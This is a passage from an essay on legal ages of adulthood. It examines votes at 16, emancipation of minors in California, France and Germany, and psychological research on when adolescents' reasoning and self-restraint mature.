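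Together, the studies give fair evidence of higher turnout, weaker evidence that having the vote makes teenagers more knowledgeable, and little evidence that 16-year-olds vote much worse than adults.

### What a mistaken vote costs

How much competence the law should demand depends partly on the harm a mistake can do. A patient who refuses a transfusion can die of her own mistake, and a teenage driver can kill a cyclist. A voter who misunderstands a party's tax policy adds one vote to a total of many thousands, so her mistake has a tiny effect on any one person.

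The same is mostly true of the whole age group. The UK has roughly 1.6 million people aged 16 and 17, or about 2,500 in an average constituency. If half of them voted and split 60 to 40 between the two leading candidates, one candidate would gain 250 votes on the other. In 2024, about 44,000 people voted in an average constituency, and the winner was usually thousands of votes ahead. In the Scottish referendum, about 110,000 people aged 16 and 17 had registered and the margin was about 384,000 votes, so they could not have changed the result even if they had all voted the same way.

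Mistakes also tend to cancel out if people make them independently. A false story that spread among teenagers could push them all in one direction, but they would still be only about 3% of the electorate, and adults fall for false stories too.

This is a good reason to set a lower standard for voting than for surgery or driving. It also supports Rushworth's defence of a higher age for members of Parliament. But it does not show how low the voting age should be, because the votes of ten-year-olds would be diluted in the same way. A single vote also does little good for the person who casts it, so 16-year-olds would gain mainly as a group. Politicians would have a reason to care about 1.6 million people whom they can now ignore with little risk.

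Testing each voter's understanding, as the Gillick test does for young patients, would in theory be more accurate than any fixed age. But when many US states required voters to pass literacy tests, officials used the tests to keep Black citizens from voting. The 1970 statute that lowered the voting age also suspended those tests nationwide. Officials who judge voters' understanding can influence who wins elections, while a doctor's misjudgment of one patient affects only that patient's treatment. A fixed age is a crude measure of understanding, but it avoids giving officials that influence.

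### Voting ages in December 2026

Britain is close to lowering its voting age to 16. The Commons passed the bill at third reading in early September 2026, with Stephen Morgan MP voting in favour (*Portsmouth’s 16- & 17-year-olds a step closer to voting*, 2026). The Lords sent it on to its next stage on 14 September (The Cambridge Town Owl, *The Representation of the People Bill*, 2026) and were still debating it in committee in late November. Lords amendments would keep the age at 18, try 17 or hold a referendum within two years. Lord Pack, a Liberal Democrat, wants an independent review of, among other things, how well the new voters understand the voting system. His proposal is listed as not yet considered (UK Parliament, *Amendment 251 to Representation of the People Bill*).

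Opponents of lowering the UK voting age say the government expects to gain from it. *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age* (Llewelyn, 2026) reports a charge of "gerrymandering the franchise" during the Lords debates. Hungary's prime minister, Péter Magyar, is open to the same suspicion. In July he backed a voting age of 16 in the country's new constitution, saying that most people under 18 are now prepared and informed enough. Népszava's *Tizenhat évre csökkentené a választójogi korhatárt Magyar Péter* (2026) remarks that young voters had won him the April election.

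Governments do not always predict correctly which party will benefit from extending the vote. Harold Wilson's Labour government lowered Britain's voting age to 18 in 1969, and the Conservatives won the first general election held under the new rule. In any case, a party's motive for extending the vote does not show whether the new voters deserve it.

Most countries still set the voting age at 18. Austria has let people vote at 16 in national elections since 2007, and Malta since 2018. Argentina, Ecuador and Cuba also have a voting age of 16. Germany let 16-year-olds vote in the 2024 European election, but lowering the age for its own parliament requires a constitutional amendment, which the Christian Democrats blocked. Iran raised its voting age from 15 to 18 in 2007.

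In 2022, New Zealand's Supreme Court declared that the voting age of 18 was inconsistent with the country's legal protection from age discrimination, which starts at 16. The court could not change the voting age itself. Jacinda Ardern's government proposed a bill to lower it to 16, but a new government withdrew the bill after the 2023 election.

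## The view that adulthood should be one status

Paul Holmes opposed votes at 16 partly because he wants the main rights and responsibilities of citizenship to begin together at 18. A better reason for a single age is that becoming an adult has considerable disadvantages for a young person, which are easy to overlook when people discuss only rights. Neatness alone is a poor reason, since Britons can drive at 17 and vote at 18, and the gap harms nobody.

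If an American girl of 17 gets on badly with her parents, they still have to house and feed her. If they beat her, a court can place her in foster care. If she steals a car, her case will usually go to a juvenile court, which tries harder than an adult court to rehabilitate her. When she turns 18, whether or not she has found a job, her parents can, in most states, tell her to leave. The state's duty to find her a home largely ends, and if she steals again, her case will go to an adult court.

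### Permissions on top of a shelter

Silbaugh thinks people underrate this shelter because they notice only the exceptions to it. Families celebrate a driving licence at 16 and a first legal drink at 21, but hardly anyone celebrates the day parents stop owing their child a home. In her account, a driving licence adds a permission without removing the shelter, so a 16-year-old who can drive still has a right to be fed. The variety of ages therefore doesn't support Hamilton's view that the age of majority has lost its point.

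The shelter includes parents' authority over who may approach a child, a kind of authority nobody has over an 18-year-old. Silbaugh retells one couple's account of their teenage son, who fell in with far-right groups online and wanted to attend a rally in Washington. They could have forbidden it, but they went with him so that they could talk over what he saw.

She accepts that the line is artificial. Full majority came at 25 in Roman law and at 21 in England by the time of Magna Carta. But she thinks an artificial line can still be useful, and that it should be judged by the resources and care it brings to young people as well as by research on their brains.

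The protections the law gives minors also depend on one another. Elizabeth Scott's *The Legal Construction of Adolescence* treats parents' authority partly as compensation for the burden of raising a child. Parents who lost all authority over a 15-year-old might become less willing to pay for her, and voters might become less willing to fund services for teenagers whom the law classed as adults. Scott suspects that something similar has already happened with crime. In the 1960s, children's advocates argued that adolescents should make more of their own decisions because they were much like adults. If the public expects rights and responsibilities to roughly match, those advocates may have weakened the case for leniency towards young offenders.

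Silbaugh expects the same result from votes at 16. An army recruiter, a credit card company, a plastic surgeon and a prosecutor could each argue that someone old enough to vote is old enough for their purposes. The campaign Vote16USA replies that it wants to change only the voting age and that every other age limit should be decided on its own merits. Silbaugh calls this "a declaration, not a plan". The prosecutor's argument is the most worrying. American courts can already move many teenagers into the adult system, and she reports that over half of the juveniles tried there are black, although black children are a small minority of young Americans. Votes at 16 would give officials who already see black children as older than they are another reason to do so.

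This is a prediction about how other people will reason, and she bases it mainly on what followed earlier extensions of the vote. The outcome isn't logically necessary, because a legislature can lower the voting age without changing parents' duty to support a 17-year-old.

Her own proposals also fit badly with a single status, because she favours protecting many people beyond 18. She notes that Vermont had extended its juvenile courts to cover 18-year-olds, and that by 2020 twenty-eight states gave some support to young people who had grown too old for foster care. Under her approach, a 20-year-old could vote, sign a lease and still go to a juvenile court. If that mixture is acceptable at 20, it is unclear why a 17-year-old couldn't vote and keep her legal protections.

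Silbaugh could answer that extra protection for a young adult does little harm, whereas giving a minor an adult right helps recruiters and prosecutors argue for treating minors as adults. That is reasonable, but it supports only a minimum level of protection up to 18, not Holmes's idea that everything should change together.

### The girl who wanted to sail round the world

In 2009 Laura Dekker, a 13-year-old Dutch girl, planned to sail round the world alone. She meant to leave that September in an eight-metre boat, but child protection officers went to court to stop her. DutchNews' *Court says ‘not yet’ to teen solo sailor* (2009) reports that they thought two years at sea would be too dangerous and that long periods alone would harm her social development. Education officials objected to the missed schooling. Dekker promised to study by email and to spend extra time in port to avoid bad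 weather.

The court told her to wait while experts looked into it. Scuttlebutt Sailing News' *Laura Dekker* (2022) describes what followed, including psychological tests, the confiscation of her boat and a threat to remove her from her parents. In July 2010 a court ended the official supervision and left the decision to her parents. She set off that summer, aged 14, and finished in January 2012, aged 16.

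In *Sailing alone*, the philosophers Anderson and Claassen (2012) discuss a 13-year-old who needed permission to sail alone, although a 30-year-old with half her skill could have gone without asking anyone. They use her case to describe what they call a demarcation dilemma. It seems right to treat like cases alike, so that anyone competent to do something may do it, whatever their age. But granting freedoms strictly in proportion to competence seems to ignore what is special about childhood, a distinct stage of life that ends at a specific age.

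They address the problem by considering what they call the regime of childhood. By this they mean children's limited liability, parents' duty to supervise them, age thresholds, and the overall purpose of giving young people a setting in which to develop autonomy, all taken together. They conclude that, all things considered, societies should not let individual children qualify early for adulthood by meeting criteria that ignore age.

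The principle of treating like cases alike is harder to apply than it looks, which helps the case for a single adult status. Criteria that ignored age would apply to adults too, and many 40-year-olds would fail a fair test of managing money or judging risk. Few people want to give those adults the legal status of minors. Anyone who would test only children needs a reason to exempt adults, and that reason will probably involve age.

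Letting children qualify as adults early would also affect those who never tried to. If a 14-year-old could become an adult by passing an assessment, some parents would push their children to take it, perhaps to stop paying for their upkeep, and some employers would prefer applicants who had passed. A child who failed would have an official record of her immaturity. One who passed would lose a minor's limited liability, so if she borrowed money for a boat and sank it, she would owe the whole debt.

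These objections concern adulthood as a whole, though, and Dekker only wanted to sail. The Dutch authorities eventually let her go without making her an adult, and her parents remained responsible for her. So the law can accommodate an exceptional child while still treating her as a child, but only if the adults in charge agree. Her safe return doesn't prove that the first court was wrong, because the delay gave her most of a year to prepare, and one successful voyage is little evidence of how dangerous such voyages are.

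### One default age, with exceptions

Scott defends 18 on more practical grounds. She would keep a default age at which people become adults for most purposes, and let lawmakers raise or lower it for particular activities. Anyone who deals with a young person, such as a landlord, then needs only a date of birth to know whether that person counts as an adult. Setting a separate age for every activity would require lawmakers to judge how much maturity each one takes. Assessing each young person individually would take still more work, so lawmakers tend to require it only when the stakes are high.

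Scott's main example of individual assessment is abortion. In 1979 the US Supreme Court held that a state requiring parental consent must give a pregnant minor the chance to show a judge that she is mature enough to decide for herself. She thinks the resulting hearings were a burden on everyone involved. Woolard and Scott, in *The Legal Regulation of Adolescence*, add that teenagers in this position would be better off if the law simply classed them as children or as adults.

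The exceptions to the default age let the law move young people into adulthood gradually, without a separate category for adolescents. An American who can drive at 16 but can't drink until 21 gets some independence, while the drinking age protects her and other people from some of her worst mistakes. Scott's account is close to Silbaugh's picture of permissions added to a protected status, but Scott considers the staggered ages a useful part of the design, while Silbaugh worries about what people will infer from them.

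Scott also argues that waiting usually does teenagers little harm, since most have no pressing need to sign contracts, and when they do, a parent's involvement is probably a good thing. That is true of a 16-year-old who wants a motorbike, but not of a 17-year-old whose mother has disappeared and who needs to rent a room this week. A default age works well only if it has good exceptions for such teenagers.

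Scott herself does not apply the simple division between children and adults to crime. She thinks bad policy came both from early reformers, who saw young offenders as innocent children, and from later politicians, who saw them as hardened adults. She wants the justice system to treat adolescents as a separate group.

Ryan, in *The Law of Emerging Adults*, would do something similar across the law for people aged roughly 18 to 25. Some American rules already treat them differently. Since 2009 people under 21 have generally needed a co-signer or their own income to get a credit card, and adult children can stay on their parents' health insurance until 26. Ryan would also phase in responsibilities, and in some cases require people to get a licence or take advice first. She admits that the research behind the idea relied heavily on American college students. It is mostly better-off families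 that provide a long, subsidised youth, and for a 19-year-old with a job and a baby, the new protections might mainly make it harder to borrow.

### Emancipation in California

A minor can sometimes become legally independent before 18 through emancipation, the procedure that comes closest to making a child an adult all at once.

In California, a minor becomes emancipated by marrying, by going on active duty in the armed forces, or by getting a declaration from a court. Only the court route involves assessing whether she can cope. According to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Emancipated Minors*, she must be at least 14, live apart from her parents willingly and with their agreement or acquiescence, and manage her own lawful finances. The judge must also find that emancipation would not be contrary to her best interest.

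Marriage involves no such inquiry into her finances, and a girl who marries at 16 and divorces at 17 stays emancipated. When Silbaugh wrote in 2020, California set no minimum age for marriage as long as a parent and a judge agreed.

**What a California minor gains and loses by emancipation**

| Kind of entitlement | Gains | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Her own wages, which her parents could otherwise take | Financial support from her parents; the child welfare court's protection from abuse and neglect |
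| Liberties | Living where she chooses without having to obey her parents | None |
| Powers | Making binding contracts, buying and selling property, suing, and consenting to any medical treatment | Cancelling a contract because of her age |
| Immunities | Her parents can no longer control her, and the juvenile court can no longer step in because she defies them or skips school | None |

A 17-year-old with a steady job and a violent father may find the gains in the first column well worth the losses. Still, the protection she gives up could matter a great deal. If a 16-year-old's husband beats her, she can go to the police like any other wife, but the child welfare court can't take charge of her as an abused child.

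Her new status is also less secure than an adult's. Kings County Superior Court's *Emancipation Packet* warns that a court may set the declaration aside if she can no longer support herself. Her parents may then have to support her again, and the notice of her petition must state this. People who turn 18 in the ordinary way don't have this protection. But she remains bound by the contracts she made while emancipated. If she signs a year's lease at 16 and loses her job in the third month, she may go back to being a minor and still owe the rent.

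An emancipated minor in California must still wait to vote and buy alcohol, and the law treats her as a child in several other respects. Micheli (2025), in *Effect of Emancipation*, counts twenty purposes for which the California code treats her as an adult. She is no longer under the juvenile court's jurisdiction over neglected and disobedient children, but she remains under its jurisdiction over children accused of crimes. An adult who has sex with her still commits an offence, unless they are married to each other. She still needs a work permit, though she can get one without her parents' help.

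Rules that still apply to emancipated minors can defeat the purpose of emancipation. In California, a 14-year-old can petition for it, but federal law still limits her to 18 hours' work in a school week. At the state's 2026 minimum wage of $16.90 an hour, she would earn about $300 a week before tax, which won't cover rent and food in most of the state. She can therefore make little use of emancipation unless she has other money, as a child actor might.

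### Who uses it

Little is known about emancipated minors or what happens to them afterwards. The United States seems to have no national count of them, and no large study has followed them into adulthood. The best-known research on California, by the law professor Carol Sanger and the psychologist Eleanor Willemsen, dates from 1992. They examined petitions in two counties and interviewed some of the teenagers. Many were leaving homes full of conflict, and parents had often encouraged the petition. California doesn't allow parents to petition, but they can still suggest it to a child they would like to stop supporting. The study is small and old, but it supports the worry that emancipation will suit some parents better than their children.

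More is known about marriage. The campaign group Unchained At Last has estimated that nearly 300,000 minors married in the United States between 2000 and 2018, most of them girls marrying adult men. If adulthood depends on one event, it matters a lot who can bring that event about. State laws differ, but marriage emancipated many of these girls without any judge asking whether they could support themselves.

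The Kings County Superior Court guide lists emancipation as only one of several options for teenagers who can't live with their parents. Living with a relative under a guardianship, for instance, gives a teenager a home without ending the right to support. The girl whose mother has disappeared would probably be better off living with an aunt than being emancipated.

### France and Germany

French law has a similar way for minors to gain independence early, but it relies more on parents. Under the Civil Code, a judge can emancipate a minor from age 16 for good reasons, normally at the request of one or both parents and after hearing the minor. Marriage emancipates a minor automatically, though people under 18 now need special permission to marry. An emancipated minor can carry out the ordinary acts of civil life like an adult, and her parents lose their authority over her.

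An emancipated minor in France still needs the same consents as any other minor to marry or be adopted. She can't set up as a trader without a judge's authorisation, and she can't vote until 18. She is better off than an emancipated minor in California in one respect, which is that she need not lose her parents' financial support. French parents' duty to contribute to a child's upkeep doesn't end automatically even at 18.

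Germany once let courts declare people adults at 18, when the age of majority was 21. It abolished the procedure in 1975, when it lowered the age of majority to 18. Minors can still gain legal capacity for narrower purposes. Parents can, with a family court's approval, authorise a minor to run a business, and she then has full legal capacity for the transactions the business involves. Parents can also authorise a minor to take a job, without court approval. She can then agree her own terms, resign, and move to another job of the same kind.

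Suppose a 16-year-old in Hamburg gets permission to sell refurbished phones online. She can order stock, hire a courier and sue a customer who doesn't pay. A supplier can hold her to her orders even if her parents later object. But she still needs their consent to buy herself an expensive guitar on credit. They still have to house her, and the juvenile court still deals with her if she steals.

Silbaugh fears that granting adult rights piecemeal will weaken the protections minors have. The German rules do remove some protection, but only in the area where they grant adult rights. When Germans turn 18, they can limit their liability for debts their parents incurred in their name to what they own on that day. The limit doesn't cover debts from an authorised business, so the phone seller has to pay her suppliers in full, even if it takes her years.

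## Whether abilities mature at different ages

Setting different ages for different rights makes sense only if the abilities those rights require mature at different ages. If a girl became able, within a few months, to weigh up an operation, turn down a pushy salesman and ignore friends who dared her to speed, a single age would suit surgery, contracts and driving equally well, and Hamilton's argument for separate ages would lose most of its force. Psychologists have studied the question for more than forty years, and much of their early work was on when teenagers can decide about medical treatment.

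### Treatment decisions at 9, 14, 18 and 21

Weithorn and Campbell (1982), in *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions*, described illnesses such as diabetes and epilepsy to 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 or 21 and asked them to choose a treatment. They scored the answers against four legal standards of competence: whether the person stated a choice, whether the choice was reasonable, whether the reasons made sense, and whether the person understood the facts. The 14-year-olds did about as well as the adults. The nine-year-olds reasoned and understood less well, but usually chose sensible treatments. They might therefore be allowed to decide under a law that required only a reasonable choice, but not under one that required understanding. *Participation of children and adolescents in healthcare, prevention and health research* (2026) cites research that children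 under 11 generally cannot give informed consent, which fits the stricter standard.

Americans who wanted girls to be allowed to decide about abortion for themselves cited studies like Weithorn and Campbell's as proof that adolescents decide as well as adults. Scott, Reppucci and Woolard (1995), in *Evaluating Adolescent Decision Making in Legal Contexts*, thought these advocates exaggerated the evidence. Most of the studies were small, used made-up cases and recruited white, middle-class volunteers. Weithorn and Campbell had 24 people at each age. A comparison between two groups of that size will miss a moderate difference (half a standard deviation) about six times in ten, so finding no difference is weak evidence that the groups decide equally well.

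The early researchers also relied on the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory that children reach a new stage of reasoning between 11 and 14 and can then apply it to any problem. By 1995 most psychologists thought that people develop similar skills at different rates for different tasks. This newer view weakened the advocates' case, because a 14-year-old who can choose a diabetes treatment may still be bad at choosing a loan. But it supports granting rights one domain at a time.

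Scott and her co-authors also raised an objection about the legal test itself. A 15-year-old may understand that stopping her epilepsy drug could bring back her seizures, and stop anyway because the drug makes her gain weight. She would pass the test for informed consent, which deliberately leaves out what a patient values. Scott and her colleagues argued that lawmakers who protect minors worry about this kind of choice, so researchers should also compare how adolescents and adults treat risk, the future, and the opinions of friends and parents. They did not say that the law should judge patients this way. Many adults stop taking drugs because of their weight and keep their right to choose.

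### Understanding a trial

In *Juveniles' Competence to Stand Trial* (2003), Grisso, Steinberg and colleagues report a much larger study of the abilities a defendant needs. They tested 927 people aged 11 to 17 and 466 aged 18 to 24 in Los Angeles, Philadelphia, northern Florida and Virginia. About half were in juvenile detention or jail, and the rest lived in similar neighbourhoods and had never spent a night locked up. Everyone took a standard test of whether a defendant understands the courtroom, can reason about a defence and can apply the information to their own case.

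Nearly a third of those aged 11 to 13 and about a fifth of those aged 14 and 15 did as badly on understanding or reasoning as adults whom courts often find incompetent to stand trial. About one in eight 16- and 17-year-olds did this badly, the same share as among the adults tested. The youngest children with low intelligence scores did worst, with about half performing at this level. This matters because many young defendants have below-average scores.

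The researchers also gave everyone three hypothetical situations and asked whether the person should answer police questions or stay silent, be open with a lawyer or hold back, and accept or refuse a plea deal. Adolescents more often chose the option that an authority wanted, such as taking the deal. A defendant may therefore understand what a plea is and still plead guilty mainly because an adult suggested it.

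The MacArthur Foundation, whose research network carried out the study, warns that the findings on competence to stand trial do not settle whether a defendant is responsible for the crime. An inexperienced driver who skids and kills someone may be fit for trial but not fully to blame. An 11-year-old may know that stabbing is wrong but be unable to follow the trial. The abilities that matter in a single criminal case may therefore develop at different ages.

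### Reasoning first, self-restraint later

Laurence Steinberg, a psychologist at Temple University who also worked on the trial study, offered a broader explanation of the difference. In 2009 Steinberg, Cauffman and colleagues reported on 935 Americans aged 10 to 30. Scores on tests of memory and verbal fluency stopped improving at about 16. Scores on what they called psychosocial maturity, which includes impulsiveness, attitudes to risk and resistance to friends' influence, kept improving well after 18, and people aged 18 to 21 still scored lower than those aged 26 and over.

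Psychologists often distinguish cold cognition, which is reasoning without hurry or strong feeling, from hot cognition, which is deciding while angry, frightened, excited or in front of friends.

In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) examined whether the gap was unique to the United States by testing 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including Sweden, Kenya and the Philippines. To test reasoning, they asked participants to hold information in memory, repeat strings of digits backwards and produce as many words as they could in a minute. To test self-restraint, they asked participants about giving in to friends and had them choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, learn to avoid the losing decks in a card game, and work on a puzzle in which moving too soon suggests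 impulsiveness.

Reasoning scores rose steeply from age 10 to about 16 and then levelled off in every country except Jordan. The age pattern for self-restraint varied much more between countries. In seven countries it rose steadily to 30. In the United States it levelled off in the twenties, in Colombia it declined after the mid-twenties, and in Jordan and Kenya it showed no clear pattern with age.

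The reasoning result is strong evidence that teenagers in very different societies stop improving on simple mental tasks at about the same age. It is weaker evidence about decisions, because repeating digits backwards is very different from choosing between surgery and medication. The study also compared people of different ages at a single point in time instead of following the same people as they grew up.

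The self-restraint results are evidence of a gap between the two kinds of ability, but they don't support any particular age at which it closes. If scores are still rising at 30, "adult level" could mean the level at 22 or at 28. The researchers had expected countries to differ, since some cultures demand more self-control from children than others. If that explains the pattern in Jordan and Kenya, self-restraint depends partly on upbringing, which would fit Buss's view that abilities depend partly on what adults ask of young people. But the tests may have worked less well in those countries.

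Laboratory experiments that provoke emotion mostly support the same conclusion. *When Does a Juvenile Become an Adult?* (Cohen, Bonnie and colleagues, 2016) reviews many of them. Teenagers playing a driving game run more yellow lights when a friend is present, while adults mostly don't. A smiling face makes teenagers more likely to press a button when they should hold back, and teenage boys especially tend to react impulsively to a frightened one. But teenagers do better on some decision tasks when money depends on the result, so excitement doesn't always impair their decisions. In surveys, they overestimate their risk of dying from illness or injury, so telling them about the dangers of speeding may achieve little.

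Several of the same researchers also tested 110 people aged 13 to 25 on a task like the one with faces. Each person did it while expecting something unpleasant, while expecting something exciting, and while expecting neither. When they expected something unpleasant, 18- to 21-year-olds controlled themselves less well than people over 21. This suggests that the gap continues past the usual age of majority, though the sample was small for such a wide age range.

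*Impulsive adolescents exhibit inefficient processing and a low decision threshold* (2025) reports an experiment in which people had to recognise facial expressions despite emotional distractions. Older participants took in the relevant information more efficiently, especially when telling anger from fear. Young adults also waited for more information before answering than adolescents did, but this difference came from people who were prone to acting rashly when upset. Among people low in that trait, age made no detectable difference to how much information they waited for. A rule that treats 16-year-olds as hasty may therefore fit only some of them.

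### Decisions with and without pressure

Icenogle and colleagues propose one legal age, perhaps 16, for situations in which hurry, emotion and coercion are unlikely to impair judgement, and another, 18 or older, for situations in which they might. Two ages would be much simpler than a separate age for each domain, and would still reflect the fact that abilities develop at different times.

It is fairly clear that voting and planned medical treatment involve calm decisions, and that driving with friends and drinking involve hurried ones. In many domains, though, the same right covers both kinds of decision.

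**The same kind of decision, with and without pressure**

| Domain | With time to think | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment | Planned surgery, after several appointments | Refusing a transfusion in an emergency |
| Voting | Comparing candidates over a campaign | Rare, since the voter is alone in the booth |
| Contracts | Comparing phone plans at home | Buying an item in a game before a countdown ends |
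| Driving | Deciding whether to take the car | Overtaking with three friends in the back |
| Crime | Planning a fraud | Joining a fight in front of friends |
| Police interview | Talking to a lawyer first | Answering an officer who wants a confession |

Lawmakers can sometimes change the conditions of a decision instead of the age at which the law allows it. A cooling-off period gives a young buyer time to reconsider, and a limit on passengers removes some of the pressure on a young driver. Such changes would let a 16-year-old use abilities she already has.

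American law doesn't follow the distinction closely. A 16-year-old can drive in most states but must wait until 18 to vote. Woolard and Scott point out that driving and drinking require many of the same abilities, yet the law allows driving at 16 and drinking at 21.

### The psychologists' two briefs

The American Psychological Association has taken opposing positions on adolescent maturity before the US Supreme Court. In *Hodgson v. Minnesota* (1990), which concerned a state law requiring girls to notify both parents before an abortion, it argued that by 14 or 15 adolescents reason about such decisions much as adults do. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), it argued that people under 18 were too immature to deserve the death penalty. The court abolished the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18, and Justice Scalia complained in his dissent that the association had reversed itself.

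Steinberg and his co-authors wrote their 2009 article largely to defend the two briefs. They argued that a girl considering an abortion usually has days or weeks to decide and can talk to a doctor, so the relevant ability is reasoning, which is mature by about 16. A teenager who commits a crime is often acting on impulse and with others, so the relevant ability is self-restraint, which matures later. On this account, the association's briefs were about different abilities, and both could be true.

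The defence works in principle but does not fit the cases perfectly. Christopher Simmons, who was 17, discussed the burglary and murder with friends beforehand and told them they could get away with it because they were minors, so he did not kill on impulse. A pregnant 15-year-old may be terrified and under pressure from her boyfriend or parents. In the 2009 results, reasoning also reached adult levels at about 16, not at the 14 or 15 that the association had claimed in the abortion case.

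One of the court's reasons for sparing Simmons does not depend on impulse. Buss explains in *Developmental Jurisprudence* (2016) that the judges relied on three differences between adolescents and adults: recklessness, susceptibility to outside pressure, and a character that is still forming. They cited Steinberg and Scott's *Less Guilty by Reason of Adolescence* (2003), which makes similar points. A boy who carefully plans a murder at 17 may still be a very different man at 30. This is a good argument against executing him, but it has little to do with his competence at the time of the crime.

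The Supreme Court later also limited life sentences without parole for young offenders, and added brain science to its reasons. Buss doubts that differences in ability fully explain these rulings. Terrance Graham, whose case the court decided in 2010, was already 19 when he was sentenced. The court wanted him to have a chance to show over many years that he had changed, but many adult offenders also change in prison. Buss thinks the court was mainly deciding how much protection the law owes people who offend as minors. *Neurodevelopmental justice* (2026), an article on criminal responsibility in Puerto Rico, cautions that differences in brain development do not translate directly into behaviour, and that risk-taking and offending often peak after many measures of brain structure have settled.

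Fischer, Stein and Heikkinen (2009) argued in *Narrow Assessments Misrepresent Development and Misguide Policy* that the 2009 pattern came from the choice of tests. If a reasoning test is too easy, most 16-year-olds score close to the top and 25-year-olds have little room to do better, so reasoning seems to stop improving at 16. Harder problems would show it improving well into adulthood. They said that self-restraint, too, could seem to stop improving at 16 if it were tested differently. They also thought the tests had too little to do with the real situations at issue, murder and abortion.

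Steinberg and colleagues replied that their tests measured the abilities that mattered in the two cases, and that their critics' alternatives did not. They also argued that if development is as variable as the critics say, the only alternative to a fixed age is to assess people one by one, which they considered impractical for the law.

Neither side won outright. A top score can't be the whole explanation, because a test that counts the words a person can produce in a minute has no top score. But the critics' main point still holds, since nobody has shown that word lists and digit strings measure the ability to decide about an abortion. The 11-country study reused some of the same tests, so it doesn't settle this. Individual assessment is sometimes practical. English doctors do it whenever they decide whether a child is Gillick competent, and since 2012 American judges have had to consider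 a young murderer's individual circumstances before imposing life without parole.

### Overlap between ages

People of the same age also differ widely, which averages by age don't show. In the 11-country study, age accounted for only 9% of the variation in self-restraint. If scores follow a bell curve around a steadily rising average, a randomly chosen 16-year-old would outscore a randomly chosen 26-year-old about one time in three. The true overlap is probably somewhat smaller, because the questionnaire and card game used to measure self-restraint are imprecise, which adds variation to the scores.

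Self-restraint may not be a single ability either. *Psychosocial maturity and institutional confinement from ages 15–22* (2026) separates it into temperance, responsibility and perspective, and examines how each affects the risk of confinement and how confinement affects each. If confinement slows the development of some of these, a court that finds a 19-year-old immature may partly be measuring the effects of an earlier court's decision to confine him.

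Younger adolescents also differ widely in maturity. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* (2022) reports on 141 children tested three times between the ages of 11 and 18 on impulse control, risky decisions and reading emotions. Their combined scores tracked age fairly well but left about half of the variation in age unexplained. Boys who were further into puberty scored as less mature than other boys of the same age. A tall boy with a deep voice may therefore be less responsible than his classmates, though a police officer or judge might assume the opposite.

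### How much ability is enough

Even a perfect measurement of ability would not determine a legal age, because someone has to decide how much ability a right requires. Researchers usually compare adolescents with the average adult, but about half of all adults fall below that average.

Grisso and colleagues used a more sensible standard. Their test counts a defendant as seriously impaired if he scores at least 1.5 standard deviations below the average for adults presumed competent. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of those adults would fall below the cutoff on any one scale. If the test's designers had chosen one standard deviation, the figure would be 16%, and many more 14-year-olds would count as impaired. The data can't settle which cutoff is right, because that depends on how bad it is to try a child who can't follow the case, compared with delaying the trial of one who can.

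Lawmakers have often set legal ages without asking for measurements of maturity. Cohen and colleagues note that all but two American states lowered the age of majority from 21 to 18 in the early 1970s, and that none of them first thoroughly studied the research on development or the likely effects on young people. The researchers think the evidence makes 18 a plausible place to draw the line but not the only one.

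Testing young people individually also requires choosing a cutoff. In Britain, *Consenting for themselves* (2025) explores an assessment that would let under-16s show, without meeting a researcher, that they are competent to join low-risk online studies. Whoever designs it must decide how many questions a 14-year-old can get wrong and still count as competent.

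## Whether lowering one age pulls the others down

Even if voting takes less self-restraint than driving, a legislature may find it hard to lower one legal age without lowering others. Silbaugh predicts that lowering the voting age to 16 would bring the age of majority down too. Her prediction can be checked against the several countries that have lowered their voting ages since the 1960s.

**Changes in the voting age and in other ages**

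| Voting age | Other ages beforehand | Other ages afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 21 to 18, 1969 | Official committee proposed majority at 18 in 1967 | Majority fell to 18 at the same time; age for standing for Parliament stayed at 21 until a 2006 act |
| US, 21 to 18 in most states, 1971 | Draft age fell to 18 in 1942; a few states had already lowered majority | Majority fell below 20 in more than 40 states by 1974 |
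| Brazil, 18 to 16, 1988 | Majority at 21 | Majority fell to 18 in 2003; adult criminal responsibility stayed at 18 |
| Austria, 18 to 16, 2007 | Majority fell from 19 to 18 in 2001 | Majority stayed at 18; tobacco age rose to 18 in 2019 and marriage age to 18 in 2025 |
| Scotland, 18 to 16, 2015 | Binding contracts at 16 since 1991 | Criminal responsibility rose from 8 to 12 |
| Japan, 20 to 18, 2016 | Age for voting in constitutional referendums set at 18 in 2007 | Majority fell to 18 in 2022; women's marriage age rose from 16 to 18; drinking age stayed at 20 |

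### The United States after 1971

The American case fits the prediction best. Goldin and Katz's *Power of the Pill* (2002) tracked the age of majority for women because it helped determine when they could get contraception without a parent's consent. That age was below 20 in seven states in 1969, 18 in 1971 and 43 in 1974. Other researchers date some of these changes differently but describe the same rapid fall. A Maryland act, printed in the Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 1973* (1973), declared everyone aged 18 or over an adult with full legal capacity and replaced 21 with 18 wherever the state's code tied rights or responsibilities to that age.

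Some young people gained from this. In 1969 an unmarried 18-year-old woman could legally get the pill without her parents' consent in nine states. By 1971 she could do so in 30, partly because states had lowered the age of majority and partly because more of them let minors consent for themselves.

Others lost support when the age of majority fell. Florida lowered its age in July 1973, and the Florida District Court of Appeal (1984) reversed an order that a divorced father pay child support until each child turned 21. Courts disagreed about older divorce settlements that promised support until "majority", which had meant 21 when the parents signed. Cheng's *The Unintended Consequences of Eighteen-Year-Old Voting* (2019) cites a Connecticut newspaper report from 1972 that the new age would take 600 people off welfare. Foster care also ended earlier, and Silbaugh notes that states could not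 spend federal foster care money on people over 18 until a 2008 law allowed it.

Hardly anyone seems to have intended these losses. Cheng found no evidence that divorced parents, or anyone else who stood to save money, had lobbied for the lower age. Both parties promised majority at 18 in their 1972 platforms. In 1970 Senator Jack Miller, who opposed votes at 18, had tried to stop states from making people wait until 21 for "full rights and responsibilities of citizenship". The other ages came down largely because politicians thought, as Paul Holmes does, that adult rights and duties should begin together.

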